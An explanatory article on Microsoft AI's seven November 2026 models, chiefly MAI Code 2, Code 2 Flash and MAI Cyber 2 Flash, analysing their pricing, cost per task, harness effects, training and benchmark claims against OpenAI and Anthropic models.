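# Microsoft's seven MAI models of November 2026 and their pricing against OpenAI and Anthropic

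## Microsoft's own AI models before November 2026

Microsoft AI (MAI), led by Mustafa Suleyman, is the division that trains Microsoft's own artificial intelligence models. On 17 November 2026, it released seven models at Microsoft's Ignite conference in San Francisco. They find security holes, write code, make pictures, hold spoken conversations, transcribe doctors' appointments and make quick decisions inside other software.

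Microsoft pitched its seven new models on cost. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) opens with customers' soaring spending on AI and their wish for models cheap enough to run day and night. Its first entries compare each model's quality and price with a competitor's. According to Microsoft, for example, MAI Cyber 2 Flash beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one security test at less than 2% of the cost per task.

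Customers reach the models through different products. Microsoft Foundry is a platform where developers rent models to build into their own software. GitHub Copilot is Microsoft's coding assistant. MDASH uses many AI agents and several models to search code for vulnerabilities and repair them. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft annuncia sette modelli AI* and Microsoft's *From model choice to your durable advantage* (2026) together cover the uses and availability of six of the models, and Microsoft (2026) covers those of the decision model.

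| Model | What it does | Where customers can use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAI Cyber 2 Flash | Finds vulnerabilities in code, confirms them and writes fixes | Only inside Microsoft products, among them MDASH |
| MAI Code 2 | Handles demanding programming work of many steps, such as restructuring a large body of code | GitHub Copilot |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | Handles everyday coding in high volume | GitHub Copilot; limited preview in Foundry |
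| MAI Image 2.7 | Generates and edits images | Bing Image Creator, as the default model; public preview in Foundry |
| MAI Realtime 1 | Holds spoken conversations, for example in customer support | Foundry |
| Dragon Copilot Transcribe | Transcribes conversations between doctors and patients | Dragon Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for clinicians |
| Microsoft Decision 1.1 | Picks from a fixed set of options, such as which department should get a complaint | Foundry, OpenRouter and Vercel |

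Some of the seven models build on earlier work, not all of it Microsoft's. Dragon Copilot Transcribe runs on MAI Transcribe 2, which came out in September. Decision 1.1 succeeds a model introduced less than six weeks earlier in *Microsoft-Decision-1* (Jaloza, 2026). On launch day, Dotson (2026) reported in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* that Decision 1.1 is built on Google's Gemma 4. Microsoft added specialised training and its own software for running the model.

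### Why Microsoft builds its own models

Microsoft has backed OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, since 2019. MagicShot's *Microsoft Just Launched 7 In-House AI Models at Build 2026* (2026) values the relationship at $13 billion. The partnership gave Microsoft OpenAI's GPT models for Bing, Word and the Azure cloud. In exchange, the old contract barred Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at most kinds of work, on its own. Microsoft trained smaller models, but it could not openly set out to compete with the most advanced ones.

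Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms for their partnership on 28 October 2025. Microsoft gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. It also kept a stake of about 27% in OpenAI and the right to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032. The following month, Suleyman announced a "superintelligence" team within Microsoft AI, which built the models of 2026.

The revised contract let Microsoft compete with OpenAI while remaining a shareholder and reseller. Microsoft is still one of OpenAI's main distributors. On 17 November, the day of its own launch, it also put OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on sale in Foundry (Microsoft, 2026). Constellation Research's *Why Microsoft AI's approach is right time, right place* therefore overstates the break when it describes the company as "out of its OpenAI contract".

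Two motives recur for Microsoft building its own models, cost and independence. When Microsoft runs somebody else's model in Copilot, part of the revenue may go to the model's owner. Windows Central's *Microsoft launches seven in‑house AI models to cut developer costs* points out that when Microsoft owns both the model and the data centre, it can pass savings on to developers. Training a model is also expensive, so the saving depends on very heavy use, which Microsoft is better placed than most to get because it can use the models in Office, Windows and GitHub. On independence, Suleyman (2026), in *Building a hill-climbing machine*, gave the purpose of the whole effort as "long term self-sufficiency for Microsoft and our partners". Microsoft now sells independence to customers as well, arguing that their expertise should not deepen their reliance on any single AI laboratory.

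### The first seven models, June 2026

The models Microsoft was promoting in early April 2026 handled speech and images. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft expands in house AI push* (2026) described MAI Transcribe 1, which turned speech into text in 25 languages from $0.36 per hour, and MAI Voice 1, which could generate a minute of audio in a second. Microsoft was already using price as a selling point, but none of these models could reason through a problem or write software.

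That changed on 2 June 2026, when Suleyman announced seven models at Build, Microsoft's conference for software developers. They were the flagship, MAI Thinking 1, along with MAI Code 1 Flash, MAI Transcribe 1.5, MAI Image 2.5, MAI Image 2.5 Flash, MAI Voice 2 and MAI Voice 2 Flash. The seven include three Flash variants, Microsoft's name for smaller and faster versions, and one of those, MAI Voice 2 Flash, was still "coming soon".

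MAI Thinking 1 was Microsoft's first reasoning model, a type that works through a problem in writing before it answers. It has about a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Because it is a mixture of experts, it uses only some of them, 35 billion, on any given piece of text. The computation for each word depends mostly on these active parameters, so such a model can store a great deal and still need fairly little computation to run. Constellation Research lists it as a 35-billion-parameter model, which understates its full size nearly thirtyfold.

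Microsoft reported these results for it:

- On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) made of software engineering problems, it scored 52.8%. Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) placed that "right alongside" Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.
- On the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, it scored 97.0%, and on the 2026 edition 94.5%. The newer score is probably the safer guide, because the older problems had been on the internet for longer and could more easily have slipped into training data.
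- In a blind comparison over 1,276 tasks, professional raters from the company Surge preferred its answers to those of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The coding comparison deserves some caution because the scores came from different companies' test set-ups. Microsoft took its rivals' scores from their official model cards, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026). The model was also in private preview at launch, as Thurrott's *Build 2026* (2026) reported, so outside checks had to wait. Microsoft announced the public preview ten weeks later, in an update of 12 August.

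Microsoft emphasized how it had trained the model almost as much as the model's scores. It did not use distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Distillation is a quick way to catch up, but Microsoft argues that a distilled model inherits its teacher's design choices and copes badly with new situations. It also argues that a company that cannot account for its training data cannot fully understand or fix the resulting model. The choice matters commercially too, because businesses worry about the licensing of the material used to train a model. Suleyman promised to train "our reasoning models" from scratch, so a decision model built on a Google foundation does not strictly break the promise, but the November family as a whole is less purely home-grown than the June statements suggested.

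MAI Code 1 Flash was the smaller of the two text models, with 5 billion active parameters, and was closer to what Microsoft would sell in November. It scored 51% on SWE-Bench Pro, less than two points behind a flagship with seven times as many active parameters. The score came from Microsoft's internal test system, and the model had special training for coding in Microsoft's own tools, so the result may be less remarkable than it looks. In GitHub Copilot, the model cost less than Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Microsoft first released it to about 10% of individual users.

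The image model had an outside measurement from the start. Arena, a website that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers, gave MAI Image 2.5 a score of 1403 (±9) for editing single images. Google's Nano Banana 2 scored 1389 (±4), so Microsoft led narrowly, with the two ranges one point apart.

Microsoft released more models in quick succession over the summer. Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026) presented specialised models for those two products on 23 July. A slide deck on Speaker Deck that runs to mid-August also lists MAI Code 1.1 Flash and MAI Cyber 1 Flash, the forerunner of November's security model. MAI Transcribe 2 came in September. 李's *微软上新三款语音AI模型* reports that a streaming version followed on 1 October, along with new voice models. The streaming model had the lowest error rate of the 38 that the testing firm Artificial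 Analysis compared. It cost $9 per 1,000 minutes, against roughly $6.50 for ElevenLabs's competing model, so Microsoft does not price all its models low.

### What a task costs

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often parts of words, and companies charge by the token. MAI Thinking 1 can take in 256,000 tokens at once. Microsoft equates this with a 600-page document, so a page is a little over 400 tokens.

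A model's list price is its published price per million tokens. Decision 1.1, which has the simplest pricing in the November launch, costs $0.042 per million tokens of input (the text it reads) on Microsoft's global service and $0.050 in the company's European data zone, with no charge for output (the text it writes). At the global rate, a million decisions of 500 input tokens each would cost $21. Most models that write text or code have separate prices for input and output. Output is usually several times more expensive because a model can read many input tokens in parallel but must write output tokens one at a time.

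Providers usually set a third price, for cached input, which matters a great deal for agents. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools to carry out a task in many steps, such as reading a file, changing a line, running a test, looking at the error and trying again. The model keeps no memory between steps, so the software around it resends the instructions and the whole history each time. By the fortieth step, nearly all of the input is repeated. The provider can store the processed form of the repeated part and charge much less for it, often around a tenth of the normal input price.

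That surrounding software, called the harness, gives the model tools, files and instructions and runs it through the task. GitHub Copilot contains one. The same model can do well in one harness and poorly in another, so an agent's benchmark score measures the model and harness together. Developers can also train a model for a particular harness. Microsoft did part of MAI Code 1 Flash's post-training (everything after the first, general stage of training) inside the Copilot harness, then used the resulting model as the starting point for its Excel model.

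Users can also choose the reasoning effort, a setting that limits how many tokens a model can use to think before it answers. Providers generally bill those tokens as output, even if users never see them. More effort tends to raise both the score and the cost, so a comparison is fair only if both come from the same setting.

The cost per task puts these pieces together. Take the number of tokens of each kind that the model uses (*n*), multiply by the price per million tokens of that kind (*p*), and add up:

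$$\text{cost per task} = \frac{n_{\text{input}} \, p_{\text{input}} + n_{\text{cached}} \, p_{\text{cached}} + n_{\text{output}} \, p_{\text{output}}}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

For input, *n* counts only uncached tokens. Suppose two models, A and B, each fix the same bug. B's list prices are half of A's, but B takes more steps and generates more reasoning tokens.

| | Model A: tokens | Model A: price per million | Model A: cost | Model B: tokens | Model B: price per million | Model B: cost |
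| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh input | 40,000 | $5.00 | $0.20 | 100,000 | $2.50 | $0.25 |
| Cached input | 400,000 | $0.50 | $0.20 | 1,200,000 | $0.25 | $0.30 |
| Output | 10,000 | $25.00 | $0.25 | 30,000 | $12.50 | $0.375 |
| Total | | | $0.65 | | | $0.925 |

The model with half the list price costs 42% more for the job. Conversely, a model with ordinary prices can be cheap to use if it uses fewer tokens. The formula also accounts for failures. If model A succeeds four times in five, each solved task costs about $0.81.

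Suleyman said at Build in June that an MAI model tuned for Excel matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 while being up to ten times more efficient. According to a footnote, the efficiency figure is a projection of output tokens per dollar, which Microsoft calculated from public GPT prices and its own prices, scaled for model size. This compares list prices, so it doesn't account for how many tokens each model needs for a task. If the tuned model needed twice as many output tokens for the same spreadsheet, a tenfold advantage would shrink to fivefold.

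By November Microsoft was citing cost per task more directly, for OpenAI's models as well as its own. When it announced GPT-6.2 Astra, it told Foundry customers that the model had been more accurate in its tests while using fewer output tokens, and that this lowered the cost per task.

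## The coding models MAI Code 2 and MAI Code 2 Flash

Microsoft split coding work between two models by difficulty. MAI Code 2 is for jobs that span a project. If an online shop changes how it charges sales tax, for example, a programmer has to find all the code that handles prices, edit perhaps a dozen files so that they still work together, run the tests and track down whatever broke. GitHub (2026) recommends MAI Code 2 for changes like this, and for deep debugging, refactoring (restructuring code without altering what it does) and reasoning about a whole repository (a project's files and their history). MAI Code 2 Flash is for smaller, more frequent requests, such as explaining an unfamiliar function, editing a few lines or fixing a routine bug.

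In *MAI Code 2 and Code 2 Flash* (2026), Microsoft AI also lists user interfaces among Code 2's strengths and promises "changes code maintainers would merge". According to TrustList's *MAI Code 2* (2026), a software directory entry, Microsoft has not yet tuned the models for fundamental scientific research or for agents that work alone over very long stretches.

### Availability, prices and size

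Every paid individual and business plan of GitHub Copilot includes Code 2. Flash is also available to students and users of the free plan. Both work in the main programming editors, on the command line, on GitHub's website and in its phone apps. In companies, the models appear automatically unless an administrator has turned off new models by default or blocked these specifically.

There is less choice outside Copilot. Flash is in a limited-access preview in Foundry, according to TrustList's *MAI Code 2 Flash* (2026). Microsoft has promised to bring both models to OpenRouter and Vercel, which sell access to many companies' models, and to Hermes, OpenCode and Kilo, but has given no dates.

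Code 2 has a promotional price of $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. Two days after the launch, Aleinikov (2026) reported in *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review* that both prices double after 17 May 2027, to $1.00 and $5.00. CloudPrice's *MAI Code 1 Flash* lists June's small coding model at $0.75 for input, $4.50 for output and $0.075 for cached input. So for six months the new, stronger model costs less per token than the small model did in June, and after that it costs somewhat more.

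The specifications of the line are public for the older models and mostly missing for the new ones:

| | MAI Code 1 Flash | MAI Code 1.1 Flash | MAI Code 2 Flash | MAI Code 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release in 2026 | 2 June | 11 August | 17 November | 17 November |
| Total parameters | 137 billion | 138 billion | Not given at launch | Not given at launch |
| Active parameters | 5 billion | 5 billion | Not given at launch | Not given at launch |
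| Context window (text the model can take in at once) | 256,000 tokens | 256,000 tokens | Not given at launch | Not given at launch |
| Price per million tokens, input and output | $0.75 and $4.50 | A quarter of its predecessor's price | No token price in the launch post | $1.00 and $5.00, half that until 17 May 2027 |

The lack of a published context window is a drawback because Microsoft recommends the model for reasoning across whole repositories. Even a published figure may not match what customers get. CloudPrice lists only 128,000 tokens for MAI Code 1 Flash, half of what Microsoft says the model can handle.

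### How Microsoft trained the line

Microsoft has explained the training of the two earlier Flash models in some detail. MAI Code 1 Flash began as a checkpoint, a saved intermediate copy, of MAI Thinking 1, the June flagship. Microsoft's *MAI-Code-1-Flash model card* (2026) places the copy at mid-training, a stage that follows the first pass over huge amounts of text and usually uses more carefully selected material. The coding model has a seventh of the flagship's active parameters, so Microsoft had to shrink the copy. The *MAI-Code-1.1-Flash model card* (2026) calls the starting point a "compressed" checkpoint but does not describe the compression.

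Three further stages turned this copy into a coding agent:

1. In a short round of supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate worked examples. This taught it to follow instructions and to write its output in the right format. The format matters because a harness can't carry out a command that it can't read.
2. In a stage that Microsoft calls "mid2", the model trained on about 2 million synthetic agentic tasks, meaning tasks that software generated rather than ones collected from working programmers. The simpler ones came first.
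3. Reinforcement learning followed, in more than 150,000 environments. For a coding agent, an environment is typically a repository with a problem to solve, tools to solve it with and some way of scoring the result.

The last stage of training needs tasks of the right difficulty. If a model solves a problem on every attempt, or on none, all its attempts get the same score, so there is no better attempt to reinforce. As the model improves, tasks that were once useful become too easy. Microsoft dealt with this partly by rewriting prompts, generating new scoring rubrics, building tasks that span a whole repository, and scoring intermediate steps as well as final results. With intermediate scoring, a model that fails a 40-step task at step 38 can still learn from the first 37 steps.

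Microsoft lists "SWE-Bench variants" among the post-training material, and three of the four coding tests on the June card belong to the SWE-Bench family. The model didn't necessarily see the test questions, but it was trained on problems of the same type, so its lead on those tests may overstate its lead on other work.

GitHub did not name the base model of the November pair, and TrustList lists none among the facts it collected from Microsoft's announcement. MAI Thinking 1 is the obvious candidate, since both earlier coding models descend from it, but that is a guess. The age of the base model matters because its training data covers only software libraries that existed before the cut-off date. Microsoft's *MAI Thinking 1 Model Card* gives a cut-off of July 2025, while the cards for the two earlier coding models give December 2025, so Microsoft apparently added newer material to them.

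Microsoft has already optimised MAI Code 2 Flash further into MAI Work Flash, which serves Microsoft 365 and the data product Fabric IQ. It had similarly built its Excel model on MAI Code 1 Flash.

### Why training inside Copilot matters

Microsoft trained MAI Code 1.1 Flash in the Copilot harness, as it had MAI Code 1 Flash. A harness has many small conventions that a model must learn. For example, it might accept an edit only if the model first quotes the old lines exactly. If a model used to other tools gets a space wrong, the edit fails and the model uses another step and more tokens to reread the file. During training in that harness, failed edits lower the model's score, so it learns to avoid them. This can both raise the pass rate and lower the cost.

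As a second reason, Microsoft argues in *Introducing MAI-Code-1-Flash* (Microsoft AI, 2026) that improvements in its own tests carry over to customers more reliably if the training, the tests and the finished product all use the same harness. That seems right for customers who stay in Copilot.

It also gives Microsoft's models an advantage in any comparison run there. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* similarly found that GPT models consistently scored higher in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding tool, than in a plain command-line harness. The gap was 25% for GPT-5 but 4% for the later GPT-5.4, so the advantage may shrink as models improve.

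In Microsoft's June model card, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 66.6% of SWE-Bench Verified problems in Microsoft's harness, using an average of 27,300 tokens. In the August card, the same model solved 69.8% with an average of 20,900 tokens, presumably because the harness or its settings had changed. Haiku's higher score cut MAI Code 1 Flash's lead from 5.0 points to 1.8.

Code 2's advantage in Copilot will matter more once the model reaches OpenCode, Kilo and the other outside tools. If Microsoft trained it the way it trained its predecessors, it will probably score highest in Copilot and slightly lower elsewhere.

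### Code 2's results, test by test

Microsoft's headline result for Code 2 is an average over four benchmarks, which Aleinikov calls the MSBench suite. Only the runs were internal to Microsoft, although Spcnet.it's *MAI Code 2* (2026) describes the benchmarks themselves as internal. Scale Labs publishes SWE-Atlas, and the coding company Cognition publishes FrontierCode. Microsoft ran every model in the command-line version of GitHub Copilot at the highest reasoning effort, with subagents (helpers that can take on parts of a model's job) switched off.

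| Test | What the model has to do | MAI Code 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Solve software engineering tasks | 73.2% | 69.0% | +4.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complete real-world coding tasks through a command line | 84.6% | 78.7% | +5.9 |
| FrontierCode v1.1 | Write changes that a project's maintainer would accept | 52.0% | 56.0% | −4.0 |
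| SWE-Atlas | Answer questions about a codebase, write tests and refactor | 43.1% | 57.5% | −14.4 |
| Average | | 63.2% | 65.3% | −2.1 |

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 64.1%. Microsoft divided Code 2's average by each competitor's and rounded down to claim that Code 2 reaches 98% of GPT-6.1 Sol's quality and 96% of Opus 5.5's. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol on the same day as Code 2, so the comparison with GPT-6.1 Sol was one version out of date at launch.

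The averages are close, but the individual results are not, and each needs a different amount of trust.

Code 2's clearest win is on Terminal-Bench, where it scored 84.6% and Opus 5.5 scored 78.7% in Copilot, but this is also the result where the harness's effect looks most suspect. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) shows that the older Opus 4.8 had already scored 78.9% or 82.7% by mid-2026, depending on the harness. Anthropic's newer model is unlikely to be worse at command-line work than its predecessor. Copilot probably suits it less well than other harnesses do, in which case part of Code 2's lead comes from the choice of harness. OpenAI reported a higher score than Code 2's for GPT-5.6 Sol, 88.8%, and 91.9% when that model could use subagents. The increase gives some idea of how much Microsoft's rule against subagents may lower the score of a model that uses them well.

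Of the four benchmarks, FrontierCode comes closest to testing Microsoft's promise of changes that maintainers would merge. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, a solution passes only if it meets every criterion that a maintainer would insist on in a code review, so working code can still fail. The full benchmark has 150 tasks, so if Microsoft used all of them, Code 2's four-point deficit amounts to six tasks, too few to support a strong conclusion. Difficulty also depends heavily on which tasks are selected. On the 50 hardest tasks in the original version, Opus 4.8, the best model at the time, scored only 13.4%.

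SWE-Atlas is different because the gap is so large. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* divides the benchmark into three parts. In the first, an agent answers questions about a complex codebase by running it and reading across many files. In the second, it writes tests that exercise real functions, and in the third, it restructures existing code. The instructions are often vague, as they are in real offices, and grading combines automatic checks with a rubric for qualities such as maintainability. The tasks can also be long. In July, Scale Labs doubled the step limit for newer models from 250 to 500 to give them more room to explore.

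Code 2 passed 43.1% of these tasks and Opus 5.5 passed 57.5%. Aleinikov calls this a "cliff" and concludes that Code 2 can't simply replace Opus 5.5 on complex, repository-scale work. This test also decides the overall ranking, since without it Code 2 would average 69.9% and Opus 5.5 would average 67.9%.

Microsoft's caveat about very long agent work explains only part of the drop. GitHub specifically recommends Code 2 for refactoring and understanding a whole repository, among other tasks, so the model's weakest score is on work close to its main intended use. For a team that wants the model for these tasks, the SWE-Atlas figure matters more than the average.

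Many developers won't use the highest effort setting every day, and it sometimes improves results only slightly. Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* tracks how well models extend the same code through a series of changes. In that test, GPT-6 Astra fully solved 14.8% of the stages at medium effort and 16.3% at extra-high effort, while the cost per stage nearly tripled, from $1.33 to $3.87. Microsoft's figures don't show how Code 2 compares with its rivals at ordinary settings.

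### Flash, and checks since the launch

Flash beat both small models that Microsoft compared it with. It averaged 61.0%, against 55.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and 53.9% for Claude Haiku 5.5, again in the Copilot command line without subagents. Flash's average covers only DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Atlas, as 吴丽 (2026) reports in *微软编程 AI 模型* on the Chinese news site DoNews. Code 2 averages 67.0% on those three tests, six points more than Flash. Code 2's 63.2% average includes a fourth test, so it isn't comparable with Flash's 61.0%, although Spcnet.it presents both as averages over the same four tests.

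A six-point gap is small given that Flash costs about a sixth as much per task, by Microsoft's figures. For many Copilot users, Flash may be the more interesting of the two releases. It also leads its rivals by enough that it would still be ahead if the tests modestly favored Microsoft's models.

In blind tests run by Microsoft, 258 annotators preferred Code 2's front-end work, the part of a program that users see, to a rival model's 64% of the time. A customer can learn something from this about how the results look and behave, but very little about the quality of the underlying code.

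Microsoft's scores had little independent confirmation in the first two weeks. On 19 November, Code 2 was not yet on the index of Artificial Analysis, the testing firm that had measured Microsoft's speech models. TrustList looked for an independent test of either model and found none. On 30 November, Spcnet.it still described the scores as unverified by third parties. The launch drew more than 330 comments on the forum Hacker News within hours, but Aleinikov found the engineers there cautious about the model pending tests by someone other than Microsoft.

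### Whether developers keep the code

Coding benchmarks test whether a model's code passes a set of tests. Microsoft can also track what Copilot users do with the code afterwards, and it has published several such measures for the earlier models. The accept rate is the share of a model's proposed code that developers accept. Code survival usually means the share of accepted code that is still in the project after a set time. If a programmer accepts a function but rewrites it the next morning, the accept rate rises but code survival does not. Return visits show whether people use the model again on other days.

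In July, Microsoft AI compared MAI Code 1 Flash with two small rivals in the editor Visual Studio Code:

- Developers accepted its code about 10% more often than code from GPT-5.4 mini or Claude Haiku 4.5.
- They were 6% more likely to return to it than to GPT-5.4 mini, and 11% more likely than to Haiku 4.5.
- Its median token use was 10% lower than that of either rival.

Microsoft released MAI Code 1.1 Flash in August. Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash* (2026) reports that code survival rose by 4% and return visits by 9% compared with the June model. The new version also used 25% fewer tokens per task, produced them 25% faster and cost a quarter as much.

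These numbers come from work on real projects rather than benchmarks, and survival is probably the best single measure of code quality. They are still hard to interpret because Microsoft doesn't give the starting level, the margin of error, or how long the code had to survive. Without the starting level, a 4% rise could mean going from 50% to 52% or from 80% to 83%.

The return visits have a more basic problem, because speed and price changed at the same time. Fewer tokens at a higher speed would cut the time spent writing by about 40%, and the price fell by three quarters. People might well come back more often to a faster and cheaper model that was no better at programming. Survival is less affected, but it would also rise if the lower price led developers to hand over more small, safe jobs, because the work would be easier.

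Version 1.1 improved unevenly across the benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Verified, its score rose from 71.6% to 72.6%, and it used a fifth fewer tokens. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, its score rose from 51.7% to 62.9%, just ahead of GPT-5.4 mini's 60.7%, but it used a fifth more tokens than the June model. The average token saving in Copilot therefore did not extend to every kind of task.

Survival figures for Code 2 and Code 2 Flash would be the most useful thing Microsoft could publish next. They take time to collect because developers must first have had a chance to remove the code. If broken down by type of task, they would also show whether Code 2's trouble with SWE-Atlas also occurs in ordinary office work.

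### The case for a "good enough" model

*At Ignite, Microsoft Makes the Case for “Good Enough” Coding Models* (Smith, 2026) describes Microsoft's bet that software teams need affordable models suited to particular tasks more than frontier performance on every job. Microsoft does not claim that Code 2 is the best coding model available.

Small models make sense for much of programming because the work is routine. Once a model can reliably rename a variable or explain an error message, using a more capable one for those tasks only adds cost. Judging by user feedback in Excel, Microsoft's small model was on a par with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for the most common tasks, even though GPT-5.6 is far more capable overall. Since October, developers have also been able to download a version of MAI Code 1.1 Flash, one of the small models, and run it on their own computers without paying per token, provided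 the machine has more than about 120 gigabytes of memory.

The main objection is that failures aren't spread evenly. Failing 5% more often on every task would be a mild nuisance, but a model that handles easy work perfectly and fails at a difficult refactoring fails where mistakes do the most harm and where its user most needs help. The SWE-Atlas result is consistent with this concern, as are two older findings about MAI Code 1 Flash.

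Microsoft tested the model on 186 trick questions, including classic puzzles with the conditions reversed, to see whether it was reasoning or just recognising patterns. Its adjusted accuracy was 85.8% overall, but it scored below 50% on questions where a familiar method leads to the wrong answer, as is often the case with difficult bugs. The model also needed 60% fewer tokens than Claude Haiku 4.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, but only 6% fewer on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It was still the better buy on SWE-Bench Pro because its pass rate was much higher than Haiku's.

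How much this matters depends on what a failure costs. Say that a cheap model costs *c*₁ per task and succeeds with probability *p*₁, while an expensive one costs *c*₂ and succeeds with probability *p*₂. If each failure costs *h* in a programmer's time, the expensive model is worth its price when

$$h > \frac{c_2 - c_1}{p_2 - p_1}$$

Microsoft puts the average cost per task at $0.309 for Code 2, at the promotional price, and $6.306 for Opus 5.5, a difference of about $6. The average pass rates are 2.1 points apart, so Opus would be worth its higher price only if a failure cost more than about $286, which few failures do. With the SWE-Atlas pass rates, which are 14.4 points apart, the threshold drops to about $42, or 25 minutes of work by a programmer who costs $100 an hour. Many failed refactorings take longer than that to fix. The calculation is rough because it applies the average cost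 of all four tests to SWE-Atlas, but it shows that the better choice can depend on which pass rates apply.

It also leaves out an option that favours Microsoft, which is to try Code 2 first and turn to Opus only if Code 2 fails. Copilot can make such choices automatically by routing requests between models. If a test fails within a minute, the first attempt has wasted 31 cents and very little time. So the argument depends largely on how quickly somebody notices the failure.

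Mistakes in a bug fix are usually quick to find if the code has good tests. They are harder to notice in the SWE-Atlas tasks. A wrong explanation of how a codebase works doesn't crash anything, weak tests still pass, and a clumsy refactoring can run perfectly but slow down everyone who works on the code for years. A cheap model is therefore a safe default when mistakes show up at once, but riskier when only someone who knows the project well would see them.

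Paying for a frontier model reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In Snorkel AI's test of code that grows through successive changes, Opus 5.5 met the core requirements in 74% of the stages but fully solved only 14%, so a team that uses the expensive model for hard tasks still has to review the results. Spcnet.it recommends trying the new models on real tasks from a team's own repositories before making either the default. Such a trial costs little with Code 2, but it needs to include some difficult tasks, and an experienced programmer needs to judge the results.

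## The security model MAI Cyber 2 Flash

In security work, a model's mistakes are often easy to catch. If a model flags a file as crashing a program, anyone can check by opening the file. MAI Cyber 2 Flash handles vulnerabilities, which are flaws in code that an attacker could exploit, in three steps.

The first step is to find a flaw. An older method, fuzzing, feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs until one makes it fail. A language model can instead read the code and work out where it might go wrong. The next step is to build a proof of concept, an input that reliably triggers the flaw. This weeds out false alarms, each of which a programmer would otherwise have to investigate. The last step is a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw without breaking anything else.

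Finding the flaw is usually the hard part. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) collected 920 past vulnerabilities from 139 open-source projects. The median codebase had about 613,000 lines, and the median repair changed seven lines.

### How MDASH divides the work

MDASH runs more than 100 specialised agents, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Unveils MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, Its First Cybersecurity AI Model*. Some look for flaws, others try to confirm them, and others write fixes. MDASH uses a small model for most of this work and a large one for the hardest tasks.

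In July 2026, Microsoft introduced MAI Cyber 1 Flash as the small model, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the large one. Microsoft's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card* (2026) describes it as a version of MAI Code 1 Flash with extra security training, so the two are the same size. MAI Cyber 1 Flash can find, validate and patch flaws, and triage them, which means deciding which to deal with first.

Microsoft has given several figures for the small model's share. *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* (Suleyman and Gallot, 2026) puts it at up to 90% of tasks. *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers* (Axios, 2026) puts it at roughly 95% of the work. The model card refers to replacing 80% of the models previously in MDASH. These figures may all be true, since they count tasks, work and models respectively.

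The new pair cost half as much as MDASH's previous best combination, which used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex. The saving is smaller than one might expect when a small model handles nine tasks in ten. The hard tasks probably account for much of the remaining cost. If so, a cheaper small model would save little more unless it could also take over some of the hard tasks.

### The July score of 95.95%

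Microsoft's headline result in July was 95.95% on CyberGym, a benchmark with 1,507 tasks from 188 software projects. In each task, an agent gets a program's code and a written description of a known flaw, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw (*CyberGym*, 2025).

The best of the four rival systems in Microsoft's chart scored 85.6%, which put MDASH more than ten points ahead. In August, however, Suleyman and Gallot added a clarification to their post, with three different scores for MDASH:

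- **95.95% for any crash.** The agent succeeds if its input crashes the program, even through a different flaw from the one in the description.
- **90.4% for the target flaw.** The agent can submit several inputs, and at least one has to trigger a known vulnerability from the test suite.
- **86.3% for a final submission.** The agent has to settle on one input. Microsoft also removed doubtful cases that the automatic grader might wrongly have accepted. This is the score on CyberGym's public leaderboard.

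The clarification doesn't include the rule used to score the rivals. If it was the strictest one, MDASH led the best rival by 0.7 points. Finding an unexpected crash can still be useful, but it doesn't complete the task the agent was given.

Part of the lead also came from the harness. MDASH had scored 88.4% with only OpenAI's models, before Microsoft added its own. If that score followed the same rule as the others, MDASH was already ahead of all four rivals.

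The security company depthfirst argues in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that small differences near the top of CyberGym mean little. Some of the remaining failures come from flaws in the test, such as a description that doesn't match the repair. A rise from 90% to 95% may therefore owe more to tuning for the benchmark than to better security work. The company wants developers to move to tests that require the agent to find an unknown vulnerability. Microsoft used a test of that kind in November.

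### A million tokens of context

MAI Cyber 2 Flash can take in one million tokens at once, according to TrustList's *MAI Cyber 2 Flash* (2026). That is four times as many as its immediate predecessor, MAI Cyber 1.1 Flash.

Even a million tokens won't hold most large programs, so the model still has to search for the relevant parts. If a line of code takes about ten tokens, only some 100,000 lines fit, or about a sixth of the median codebase that Shi and colleagues collected.

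Reading as much code as possible may not be a good strategy. Shi and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two harnesses with the same budget. It succeeded on 10.6% of tasks in Claude Code, which searches for relevant passages, and on 5.4% in OpenHands, which tends to read whole files. Some agents in the study failed because they had filled their context with long files and program output. The larger window is probably more useful for keeping track of a long investigation than for reading more code.

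Long investigations also make the price of cached input important. Microsoft lists the following prices per million tokens:

| | MAI Cyber 2 Flash | GPT-6 Astra on Azure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| Cached input | $0.01 | $1.00 |
| Output | $0.50 | $50.00 |

If an investigation takes 100 steps and the model rereads an average of 500,000 cached tokens at each step, the rereading alone would cost $50 with Astra and 50 cents with Microsoft's model.

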